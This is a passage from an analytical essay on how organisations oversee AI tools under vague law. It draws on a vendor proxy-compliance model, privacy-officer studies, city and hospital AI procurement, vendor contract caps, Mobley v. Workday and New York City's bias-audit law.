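The employer in these examples does its own checks on the tool. In practice, much of the work of making a tool safer falls to the vendor, who also controls much of the information about it. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this relationship in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*.

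The vendor moves first. It chooses how open its system will be to inspection (t) and how much to do to reduce harm, which they call mitigation (e). The deployer buys only if t reaches a fixed minimum, such as the documentation a tender requires, and then decides how much to monitor the system (m). The chance of harm is the starting risk minus e. The chance that usable evidence of harm emerges, p, rises with both t and m. Independent auditors can add to that pressure by an amount Δ, which the vendor cannot block. The vendor's expected penalty is

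λF × (chance of harm) × (p + Δ)

where λF is the scale of the penalties.

The vendor opens its system exactly as far as the tender requires, because going further would cost money and make a penalty more likely. It then reduces harm only until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in penalties. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance if the vendor stops short of the level that is best for society. The cost of switching to another vendor (s) makes this worse, because a deployer that cannot credibly threaten to leave gains less from finding faults and so monitors less, which lowers the vendor's risk of a penalty.

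Proxy compliance ends when independent auditing is strong enough:

Δ ≥ kE/λF − H

Here E is the socially best amount of mitigation, k measures how steeply the cost of mitigation rises, and H is the pressure already on the vendor from its required openness and the deployer's monitoring. If the right-hand side is negative, no extra auditing is needed.

In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the starting risk of harm is 60 per cent. With high switching costs and no independent auditing, the vendor reduces it only to 37 per cent. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27 per cent. Harm disappears once the strength of auditing, Δ, reaches about 0.42, whatever the switching cost. They describe this as tipping the system from proxy compliance to accountability, but mitigation rises steadily as auditing gets stronger, with no jump at the threshold, so even auditing well below it would do some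 good.

They also describe proxy compliance as what happens when visible signals are cheaper than real mitigation, but the price of the signal doesn't appear in the condition. Openness only has to be cheap enough for the vendor to want the sale, and mitigation stays low because evidence is scarce. The employer's file was an empty signal, but openness makes harm easier to detect, so a tender that demanded more openness would lead to more mitigation. Whether a real questionnaire has that effect depends on whether the answers would help anyone find a fault.

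Burnat and Davidson chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their model has one vendor and one round of dealing, so the vendor cannot lose future customers through a bad reputation. The model also assumes that everyone knows the starting risk, which is rarely true of a new AI system. Burnat and Davidson also warn that auditing can itself become a ceremony if the vendor controls what auditors see or publish, in which case it adds little to Δ.

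More importantly for deployers facing unclear law, everyone in the economic model knows what the law requires. The model explains how paperwork and harm can coexist when evidence is scarce, and that explanation would hold even if the statute were clear. It also describes a vendor selling to a customer, not a frontier laboratory overseeing an AI system that it uses itself.

One of its results is that when auditing forces the vendor to make the system safer, the deployer monitors less because there is less harm to find. This makes deployers' spending an unreliable measure of oversight, since a falling monitoring budget could mean either that the deployer has given up or that the tool has improved.

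### Employers that don't know the odds or can't pay

An obvious objection to all these models is that employers don't know the actual probabilities of liability. Craswell notes that what matters is the firm's own estimate of its chances, and those estimates come largely from advisers, who may exaggerate the threat as they did with wrongful dismissal. In this model exaggeration could increase care, but only if employers also believe that care would improve their odds. If advisers say that the danger is great and that a well-kept file is the best protection, employers will put their effort into files rather than care.

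The theory has long had little evidence behind it. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that it had produced "neither useful predictions of outcomes nor the foundation for specific proposals". *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) still described the theory's central result as largely undeveloped, and argued that less uncertainty tends to make firms adopt more compliant positions. That is closer to what the example implies for wide doubt than for mild doubt, and doubt about AI law so far seems wide rather than mild.

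Liability is a weaker threat to a company that can't pay full damages. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* gives this as one of two reasons why liability alone doesn't reduce risk enough; the other is that victims may not sue. Suppose the employer under mild doubt could pay only a fifth of any damages before going bankrupt. Taking no care would then cost it 20, less than any other choice, so it would cut its spending on care from 30 to nothing. A small recruitment agency with a risky tool may be in this position, but a large bank is not.

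Insurance can weaken the threat of liability for companies that could pay damages. If the insurer covers the loss and charges careful and careless employers the same premium, the employer saves nothing by being careful. An insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting its customers and setting premiums by what it finds. In January 2026, some insurers excluded generative AI from cover, which Bauer treats as leaving firms with only their own capital to back their promises. That gives a well-funded deployer more reason to be careful, but applicants harmed by one with little money may get nothing.

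Unpredictable courts can also affect whether a company uses a tool at all. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that legal risk discourages useful as well as careless activity. They propose that regulators set safety standards in advance and that firms which meet them face reduced liability or none. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find that rules set before an accident can correct the distortions that uncertain negligence law creates.

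A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from liability if it has taken specified steps. In the worked example, a safe harbour for any employer that spends 20 on care would work under both mild and wide doubt. The employer would pay 20 and face no damages, whereas it pays 31.65 under mild doubt and 28 under wide doubt. This is also slightly cheaper than buying the file and taking no care. Applicants would lose their claims for the remaining harm of 40, and someone would have to check that the employer had taken that much care. If the regulator accepted a training certificate as proof, the certificate would serve the same purpose as the file, except that it would remove liability altogether.

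## The view that open standards and active regulators produce real investment

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan view vague law more favorably than Edelman and the economists do. They are professors at the University of California, Berkeley, who study how companies handle personal data. In their account, leading companies gave privacy officers senior posts and a role in designing products because the companies had a broad duty to treat people's data fairly and the regulator enforcing it was hard to predict.

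In a 1994 study of seven American companies, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that most had neglected privacy. Some had no policy in important areas, others ignored the policies they had, and executives left the subject to mid-level managers. "We don't usually know the right answer, we just try something," one manager told him. Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law and recommended clearer rules on the European model. Congress never passed a comprehensive privacy law, yet by 2012 many large companies had a chief privacy officer, accounting firms were selling privacy audits, and the IAPP had more than 12,000 members. Bamberger and Mulligan set out to explain this growth in *Privacy in Europe* (2013).

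### The officers and their companies

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States whom others in the field had named as leaders. The 2013 article added Germany, France and Spain, and drew on more than sixty interviews from 2008 to 2012, most about two hours long. Academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists made the nominations, and most of the people they named worked for large companies. In an interview about their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove, a privacy law professor, that they had since added Britain and done more than 100 interviews, including some with engineers at the same firms.

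The American officers treated the statutes as a minimum. They described their job as keeping up with what customers expected, which changed with every new product. One recalled being hired to build "a wonderful privacy program" and left to decide what that meant. These officers sat in or near senior management and had people throughout the business. One company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their own units. Another gave managers software that took each project through a series of privacy checkpoints.

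Leading German firms looked much the same. German law requires companies above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer and protects that person's job and access to the board. The officers also had allies in the works councils, which negotiate with management on employees' behalf and have a legal say over workplace monitoring.

France and Spain were under the same EU privacy directive as Germany, but their regulators concentrated on formalities such as registering databases and documenting consent. Spanish firms mostly kept privacy in a central legal team that had little contact with product designers. French firms varied more but also concentrated on the formal requirements. Officers in both countries often said that full compliance was impossible, while the Germans were confident that they complied. A French officer who had worked in all these countries thought that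 by compliance the Germans meant running a sound compliance programme, while the others relied more on completed formalities as proof.

The publisher's summary of Penguin's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024) credits the countries with "more ambiguous regulation" with the strongest privacy management. That is too simple for Germany, whose law is far more detailed than American law and makes a privacy officer compulsory. The study's design also favours the United States, because Bamberger and Mulligan identified their best practices in American firms and then looked for them in Europe. American firms' strong results are therefore unsurprising. The German result is more informative, because a very different legal system had produced similar privacy departments.

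### From an open duty to a budget

Bamberger and Mulligan begin their explanation with a duty that companies can never finish meeting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban doesn't mention phones or location data, so a company launching an app that tracks its users has to work out for itself what would be unfair.

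Someone has to enforce an open duty, and in 1995, a year after Smith's study appeared, the FTC began to apply its general powers to data privacy. It held public workshops, inspected websites, took up complaints from campaign groups and brought cases. It also pursued some practices even though companies had disclosed them to customers. In the economists' terms, this reduced the credit a company could earn from its file. A well-drafted privacy notice no longer guaranteed safety, and firms had to consider whether the practice itself was fair.

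However, the regulator also had to be somewhat predictable. Otherwise, companies would have faced the wide uncertainty that economists describe, in which extra care hardly improves the odds of escaping liability. The FTC's workshops, reports and settlements showed its general direction, though not which practice it would target next. Spain shows what can happen when firms see no way to improve their odds. Its regulator imposed well-publicised fines, but some companies regarded these as inevitable, and consumer groups used the cases to extract money instead of pressing for changes in how firms used data.

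Scandals then brought privacy to boards' attention. By the time of the study, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, so lapses that would have gone unnoticed became news. Bad publicity could also have this effect without a new legal duty. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Members of Congress called the company's leaders moral "pygmies". Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in between, but that Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and set up a human rights programme. The two episodes involved different governments and different legal options, so these changes may not fully explain why Yahoo acted differently.

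Professional networks helped officers act on this alarm. Officers met through the IAPP and copied one another's programmes. One said that a request for $500,000 to research customer consent would fail because nobody outside the profession understood the subject. Free advice from companies with large programmes was therefore valuable, the officer said. American ideas about the officer's role also spread to Europe through these networks.

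The final step is that the officers gained authority inside the firm. Because no manager could look up the answer, executives deferred to the officer who followed the regulator, the campaigners and the press. The officers thereby gained discretion, staff and a say in products before the main design decisions were made. Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that these changes came about "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity".

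Precise rules play a larger part in their own evidence than that phrase suggests. Breach-notification laws are quite specific, and so is the German duty to appoint a privacy officer. Deference to experts can also stem from the experts' self-interest. Like the personnel specialists who exaggerated the risk of wrongful-dismissal suits, privacy officers had an interest in making the law seem dangerous and hard to understand.

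### What AI deployers have and lack

An employer that uses a CV-ranking tool already has an open-ended duty under American civil-rights law, and will have another in the EU if Article 26 of the AI Act comes to cover its tool. It can also draw on a network of privacy professionals. Bamberger and Mulligan predicted that privacy officers would take on machine learning and questions of fairness, and the IAPP now advises deployers on the AI Act. But a network can spread paperwork as easily as good practice. For example, the IAPP advises deployers to keep an approved classification note.

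Credible enforcers are mostly missing. No authority can yet enforce the EU's high-risk duties, and New York City has enforced its hiring-audit law only weakly. The FTC still has broad powers, but its leadership may be less inclined to use them. In AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief No Easy Answers on Privacy Only Trade Offs*, an interview in the advertising trade press, the agency's consumer protection chief said it should focus on enforcing the specific privacy statutes that Congress had passed. A regulator that kept to those statutes would be much easier to predict than the one the privacy officers described, though an interview is weaker evidence than a record of cases.

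An AI error can become a public scandal only if someone outside the company can see it. Air Canada's customer knew what the chatbot had promised, and the Munich publisher could read what Google's overview said about it, but a woman whom a hiring tool ranks 140th sees only a rejection. Article 26 requires a deployer that finds a serious risk to tell the vendor and the regulator, whereas the American breach laws required companies to tell the people affected. A similar duty to notify applicants when a tool had ranked them wrongly would probably get more attention from a board than another policy document would.

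Internal authority is the step most likely to fail if the earlier ones are missing. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, but not the job protection and access to the board that German privacy officers have. Most of the privacy officers worked for companies that could redesign their own products, but an employer that licenses a ranking tool can usually change only its settings and how recruiters use it. Its overseer would therefore need the power to refuse the purchase or switch the tool off.

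### What the engineers remembered

A privacy officer can write an excellent policy without designing any products, so Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, asked engineers, programmers and lawyers whether such policies had reached their work. The article draws on forty interviews from a larger project in 2016 and 2017. The engineers had worked for American technology companies, from start-ups to Google, Facebook and LinkedIn, and the lawyers worked at private firms.

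Most of them understood privacy much more narrowly than the officers did. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data. Others equated it with security, and one engineer said many colleagues believed "if I encrypt the data, it's private". Both ideas are easier to build into a product than customers' changing expectations, but neither would stop a company from using data in ways its customers would resent.

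Few engineers remembered discussing a design with a privacy specialist. Eleven people recalled hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case through a five-minute video. Many had never heard of the checklists and assessments the officers had described. When a privacy question came up, the engineers usually decided it themselves, in teams almost entirely of engineers.

Google had a large privacy staff, but its privacy review was nominal. Members of its dedicated privacy team were supposed to work alongside designers. Former employees told Waldman that the team acted more like a separate department that approved products at the end and mainly asked whether someone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

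The lawyers were no closer to the product. Most relied on a client's in-house lawyers or chief technology officer to explain how it used data, and few spoke to its engineers. One admitted to writing privacy policies with the FTC in mind because nobody else read them, but that attention to the regulator produced only a document. At one New York technology company, by contrast, the former general counsel cited the "fairly low risk" of FTC action as a reason not to press engineers to change a design.

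### Leaders and builders

Bamberger and Mulligan chose people with a reputation for doing privacy well, and said that their results did not describe companies in general. Their interviews can show that a company under an open duty is able to build a serious privacy department, and how its officers explain their own influence, but not how often companies build such departments. Officers also have reason to speak well of their programmes, although the researchers also checked organisation charts and internal documents.

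This problem weakens the comparison between countries less than it weakens the description of any one firm. If experts in each country named the best officers they knew, the leading officers in Spain had less influence over products than those in Germany, whatever ordinary firms were doing. But the four countries differ in many ways besides the wording of their rules, and Bamberger and Mulligan themselves give weight to Germany's works councils and America's campaign groups.

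Waldman found about a third of the participants in his larger project through referrals from other participants, which tends to produce people with similar views. He recruited others at conferences and through a mailing list, and he says that the sample does not represent all engineers. The interviews show that a privacy programme can exist at a well-known company while people building its products hardly notice it. But he didn't match engineers with officers at the same firms, so the interviews cannot show that any particular officer failed. An engineer who never meets the privacy team might still work from a specification that the team changed months earlier.

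That last possibility can't explain everything, because a checkpoint that engineers are supposed to complete isn't working if they have never heard of it. The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that a small group of companies made real investments, many others did not, and even large programmes often never reached the design team. Neither study counted outcomes that would settle the matter, such as how many features a company dropped or redesigned after a privacy review. Seniority and staff numbers measure what a company spends, but a senior officer with a staff of 300 can still approve every feature.

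### Whether ambiguity does harm by itself

Bamberger and Mulligan agree with Edelman that organisations under a vague law help to decide what it means. They borrow her word "managerialization" approvingly, to describe how companies turn privacy into a matter of business risk. Edelman saw this process weaken the law's aim, but they think it gets privacy a budget and an early place in design, provided that regulators, campaigners or employees outside management's control keep contesting what the company decides.

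| Setting | What the law asked for | Enforcement | What the firms studied did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Smith's 1994 study | Vague duties with many gaps | Little | Mostly neglected privacy |
| United States, 2008–2012 | Fair treatment, loosely defined | Active, hard to predict | Gave officers rank and staff |
| Germany | Detailed duties that still needed interpretation, and a compulsory officer | Mostly advisory, with pressure from works councils | Gave officers rank and staff |
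| Spain | Detailed formalities | Active, with public fines | Concentrated on formalities |
| France | Detailed registration rules | Prominent inspections only recently | Mostly concentrated on formalities |

The two American cases are the best evidence that ambiguity need not lead to empty compliance. The law was vague in both, and companies started to invest after the FTC became active. However, breach laws and the growth of the internet also changed conditions over the same period, and Smith did not choose his companies by reputation. France gives the view some support, since several officers there said that recent inspections had led their firms to look beyond the formalities. Spain shows that enforcement alone is not enough, because companies will work on perfecting their forms if that is mainly what inspectors check.

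Waldman's interviews nevertheless suggest that ambiguity itself does some harm. Engineers who could not say what privacy required replaced it with something they could build. Enforcement seemed to help most when it removed doubt about what was required. Staff at companies under strong FTC orders, which demanded more than a general "privacy program", could describe specific ways they built privacy into their designs. Staff were much vaguer at companies whose orders had led only to a fine or one or two new hires. To protect the people he interviewed, Waldman did not name the companies with strong orders, so nobody else can check how much the orders differed.

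An open duty may therefore work reasonably well for a senior officer who has time to interpret it and a regulator to worry about, but badly for the person who has to carry it out. A recruiter needs concrete instructions on matters such as when she may overrule the ranking tool, and an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to write them.

Bamberger and Mulligan's account also implies that the EU's technical standards, once published, could lead deployers to put more effort into documents and less into testing. The risk would be greatest in countries whose inspectors check each listed item and never ask whether a reviewer has changed a ranking.

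## The view that purchasing routines matter more than the law

An overseer can refuse a bad tool only if she hears about it before her employer signs the contract. The accounts so far mostly concern how a deployer responds to doubt about the law, on the assumption that it is fairly free to choose. According to a fourth view, purchasing routines have usually removed much of that freedom by the time anyone thinks about liability. A price limit determines whether a specialist examines the tool. The vendor's standard contract limits what the buyer can inspect, and the buyer's skill and bargaining power determine whether it can negotiate better terms.

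### How seven cities buy AI

The most detailed evidence comes from local government. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They also read purchasing handbooks and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on what vendors would sell them.

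A full competitive purchase tends to follow six steps, which Johnson and colleagues condense into five in their slides on the study: a department identifies a need, the city invites proposals, officials score them and pick a winner, the two sides negotiate a contract, and the department starts using the product. Like public buyers in Europe, the city can raise concerns about harm in the invitation, the scoring or the contract.

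A city can easily miss these chances when it scores vendors, because a vendor loses no points for making errors if no criterion covers them. One procurement specialist described a past IT purchase in which ten colleagues scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The best three candidates then gave a demonstration.

Both sides usually start contract talks from templates written by their lawyers. The cities' templates covered issues such as data security and data ownership. An employee who negotiated indemnities with AI vendors described having to settle questions like "Will the vendor cover [the city] if we get sued for bias?" Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that the contract entitled it to only five support calls.

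Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall. Three employees regretted the terms of a contract after the system had caused harm, and cities often did not renegotiate. An employer that had to sign before using a CV-ranking tool could not test it on past applications unless the vendor agreed to a pilot.

### Ways around the full process

Much of the AI in these cities never went through all the steps.

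| Route | How the tool arrives | What the city may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase below a price threshold | An employee pays with a government card or signs up for a free service | Competing bids, negotiated terms and sometimes any central record |
| Reused contract | The city joins a contract that another government negotiated | The chance to add its own terms on AI |
| Donation or research collaboration | A company, foundation or university supplies it free | Review by the procurement department |
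| New feature in existing software | The vendor adds AI to a product the city already uses | A fresh decision to buy |

Price thresholds are meant to let officials concentrate on expensive purchases. One city's procurement director described this as a way to "triage risk". However, price is a poor guide to the risks of AI. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information and confidential government business to its vendor. Johnson and colleagues also cite the predictive policing software that Palantir donated to New Orleans.

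They conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. Nineteen interviews cannot establish that share, and some interviewees did not know what their colleagues were using. But even if only a large minority of tools arrive this way, a rule that adds questions to formal tenders will miss them. The same applies to the vendor fact sheet that some cities have borrowed from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments.

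Cities can avoid gaps in oversight. One large city sends anything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review. In another, an IT leader said purchases below a certain price were hard to see until a department had already made them. Both cities faced the same federal law, so doubt about that law can't explain the difference.

### Skill and bargaining power

A review helps only if the reviewers know what to look for. The cities' IT departments traditionally checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems. They generally assumed that it worked as programmed, which is reasonable for a payroll system but not for a machine-learning model. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give residents false information.

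Asking vendors better questions did not always help. A privacy manager whose department asked for performance figures could not tell a good figure from a bad one. Vendors measured performance on their own private data, which made their products hard to compare. Three employees said that vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group.

One IT director declined to buy an AI product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before such purchases and considered that answer unacceptable. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. This is consistent with Kalev and colleagues' finding that diversity training did little unless somebody was responsible for results. But the director's refusal is only one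 case, and a city willing to require AI reviews may also have been more willing to do without the product.

Buyers usually have less bargaining power after the purchase. Six employees described struggling to disable AI features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a video-call service is much easier to replace than a records system. Burnat and Davidson's model predicts that buyers who cannot easily leave will also monitor less. The interviews only partly support this. Four employees had tested products themselves, including one whose department had to invent its own measures for a gunshot detector, while seven thought monitoring was the vendor's job.

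### Which hospitals test their models

The city study has no national figures, but some exist for hospitals. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey to count the hospitals that check predictive models on their own patients' data. These models estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or fall. A model that worked well elsewhere may fail locally because the patients differ or staff record information differently.

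Sixty-five per cent of hospitals used such models, and 79 per cent of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61 per cent had tested them locally for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test.

These figures leave out hospitals that tested only a minority of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a separate study, reports nearly identical rates for 2023, counting only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. By 2024 the rates had risen to 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias. But the share testing most of their models for bias rose from 46 to 62 per cent among members of health systems and only from 30 to 31 per cent among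 independent hospitals, which widened the gap between them.

Hospitals reported all of this themselves, and the survey did not cover what they did with the results. In 2024, about a fifth of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can go wrong without local testing. Epic, the leading supplier of hospital records systems, built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses had not recognised how bad it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

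An earlier purchase can also shape which AI a hospital uses. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81 per cent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Hospitals with Epic's records system were about 20 percentage points more likely to use either predictive or generative AI than hospitals with other systems, after allowing for size, finances and other characteristics. A hospital may have chosen that system long before it considered AI. But other suppliers can still sell to hospitals, since 85 per cent of those using generative AI got at least some of it from a third party.

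### What contracts do with the risk

Companies that buy AI also work from standard terms, which can shift much of an uncertain loss from one party to the other. A liability cap limits the total the vendor will pay, so even a generous indemnity can be worth little unless the contract exempts it from the cap.

Suppose an employer pays €60,000 a year for its ranking tool, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the tool then costs the employer €1.5 million in payments to rejected applicants, it can recover at most 4 per cent of that from the vendor. According to a National Law Review guide to AI contracts, caps are typically tied to fees, sometimes with a multiplier. Tripling the cap would still leave the employer with 88 per cent of the loss.

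Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81 per cent of software vendors generally. Only 33 per cent of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, such as a copyright suit over the system's output, and that indemnity would not cover discrimination claims. The data come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts and so benefits if buyers worry about them. Still, the small difference in caps suggests that AI vendors mostly inherited this protection from ordinary software contracts rather than inventing it in response to doubt about AI law.

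Lawyers have been slow to revise those contracts. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely included terms specific to AI. Some of these deals may have involved no AI, and companies don't publish most of their contracts. Still, if legal doubt were making large buyers much more careful, more of these agreements would probably include such terms.

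The vendor may therefore bear little of the loss even though it is best able to fix the tool, while the employer bears most of it and cannot change the algorithm. Even an uncapped indemnity depends on the vendor's ability to pay, which is less certain now that some insurers exclude AI losses. The National Law Review guide suggests that a buyer whose vendor refuses to cover biased outputs should ask instead for duties to detect bias or keep a human involved. Those duties could lead to real testing, or they could require only that someone formally approve the outputs.

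### Whether the vendor answers for the customer's decisions

Contracts divide a loss between the companies that sign them, but they don't determine whom a rejected applicant may sue. That question is before a federal court in California in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected for every one, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

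Federal civil-rights law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than merely applying the employers' criteria. A vendor would not be an agent just because an employer used its spreadsheet program to filter out older applicants.

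In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) defends this reasoning and applies it to tools that only make recommendations. In his view, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the tool, but not if they treat its output as one consideration among several. Nominal human review would then expose the vendor to liability, giving it a reason to care how its customers' recruiters use the tool. It could respond by making rankings easier to question or, at lower cost, by requiring every customer to certify that a person had made the decision.

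In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join Mobley in a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court kept claims under California law in the case (Hoff 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). In July it refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law.

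On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to reject wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer switches on and configures the features. It also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because most people who join such a lawsuit have been turned down. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

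If Workday wins on the agency question, employers alone may be liable for rankings they cannot inspect. If Mobley wins, applicants could claim directly from Workday, and the cap in its customer contracts would not bind them. Workday might then demand that customers indemnify it. Chang welcomes such bargaining and expects the two sides to reallocate the risk at arm's length. The cities' experience suggests that a small buyer would more likely just be asked to accept the new terms.

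### Purchasing rules are also law

An obvious objection is that this view counts legal requirements as routines. Price thresholds and competitive tenders exist largely because legislatures and councils required them, and the same bodies can change them. A city could require a review of every AI tool, free or not, without waiting for a court to clarify negligence law. The IT director was applying such a policy when she walked away from her vendor.

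Existing laws had already changed what some cities asked about AI tools. In cities with surveillance ordinances, public oversight procedures also covered certain AI tools. Staff in cities without surveillance or privacy policies spoke much more positively about AI for policing. Clear legal duties could also solve part of the skill problem. The privacy manager who could not interpret a vendor's figures wanted a threshold for acceptable accuracy, which a regulator could set.

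Companies can also change their purchasing templates in response to a law, even before it applies. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, a software company's AI compliance lead complained that business customers were demanding the documentation the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, although the company's tools only did tasks such as suggesting datasets. A vendor has an interest in calling such requests excessive. But if the account is right, purchasing departments responded to the Act quickly and ignored its distinction between high and low risk. Edelman's theory also predicts that companies will disregard how much harm a tool could do.

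Defenders of the purchasing view can accept most of this. They argue that a new duty affects oversight only if it covers the ways buyers actually acquire tools and gives someone the skill and power to act on it. A model contract clause, for example, has no effect on a tool that an employee bought with a card. Johnson and colleagues themselves doubt that purchasing power is enough. Several employees they interviewed thought vendors should have to meet a basic standard of openness about data before selling to anyone, which would require regulating vendors directly.

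### Telling inability from unwillingness

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* relays possible reasons from Nong and her colleagues for why hospitals don't test: cost and missing technical skills, but also the lack of a financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing. If hospitals lack the staff to test, a heavier penalty may just make them poorer or push them to drop useful tools. Free training may change little for hospitals that skip testing because they face no consequences.

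The link between money and testing fits each of these explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them. A rich hospital can afford analysts, but it also has more to lose in a lawsuit, so the economic account of liability predicts the same link. Edelman's account also predicts it, because on that account large, visible organisations adopt new procedures first.

At least 17 per cent of hospitals with models tested them for accuracy but not for bias, since 61 per cent tested for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Those hospitals already had usable data and somebody able to analyse them. Some may have had too few patients from minority groups to measure differences reliably, but lack of capacity is a less convincing excuse for the rest. In an interview with Tradeoffs, a health policy news organisation, Nong said she believed transparency rules were prompting more testing for bias, though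 she also thought poorer hospitals needed resources.

An experiment could help show whether hospitals fail to test because they lack capacity or incentives. Researchers could offer free testing software and an analyst's time to a random half of a group of independent hospitals, leaving their legal duties unchanged. A large rise in testing would point to lack of capacity. If few hospitals took up the offer, incentives would be the likelier problem. A new duty to test that came without any support would do the reverse, changing incentives but not capacity. If hospitals that belong to larger systems complied and independent hospitals did not, that would suggest the independent hospitals lacked the means to test.

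Researchers could also compare AI tools priced just below and just above cities' thresholds for purchasing review, which should be about equally risky. If the more expensive tools regularly came with audit rights and error rates and the cheaper ones did not, the purchasing routine would explain the difference. A cluster of purchases just below the threshold would suggest that departments were avoiding review, which is a problem of incentives. California offers a possible test of whether clearer law changes contracts. Since October 2025, its employment rules have defined an employer's "agent" to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated system. Researchers could check whether vendors' terms have since changed more for Californian employers than for employers elsewhere.

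These comparisons also need a record of what buyers did with bad results. A hospital might test its sepsis model, find that it misses most cases, and keep it because it comes with the records system. Such a hospital is able and willing to test but has no practical way to replace the product.

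## Do deployers comply when they decide whether a rule covers them?

A duty to test a hiring tool doesn't help applicants if the employer concludes that its tool is exempt. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, employers have been concluding, rightly or wrongly, that their tools are exempt. Few employers have posted an audit, but it is much harder to tell how many were required to post one.

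### What the law asks for

An employer may not use a covered tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in New York City at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements.

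The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In one of the rule's examples, a CV-screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

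Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule, but the city did not adopt it. In another example from the city's rule, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 on a "culture fit" score. Under Local Law 144, an employer with that result could post it and keep using the tool, though the employer might then face a claim under federal law.

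### How a ranking tool can fall outside

The law covers software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, if an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rule, an employer does this when it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

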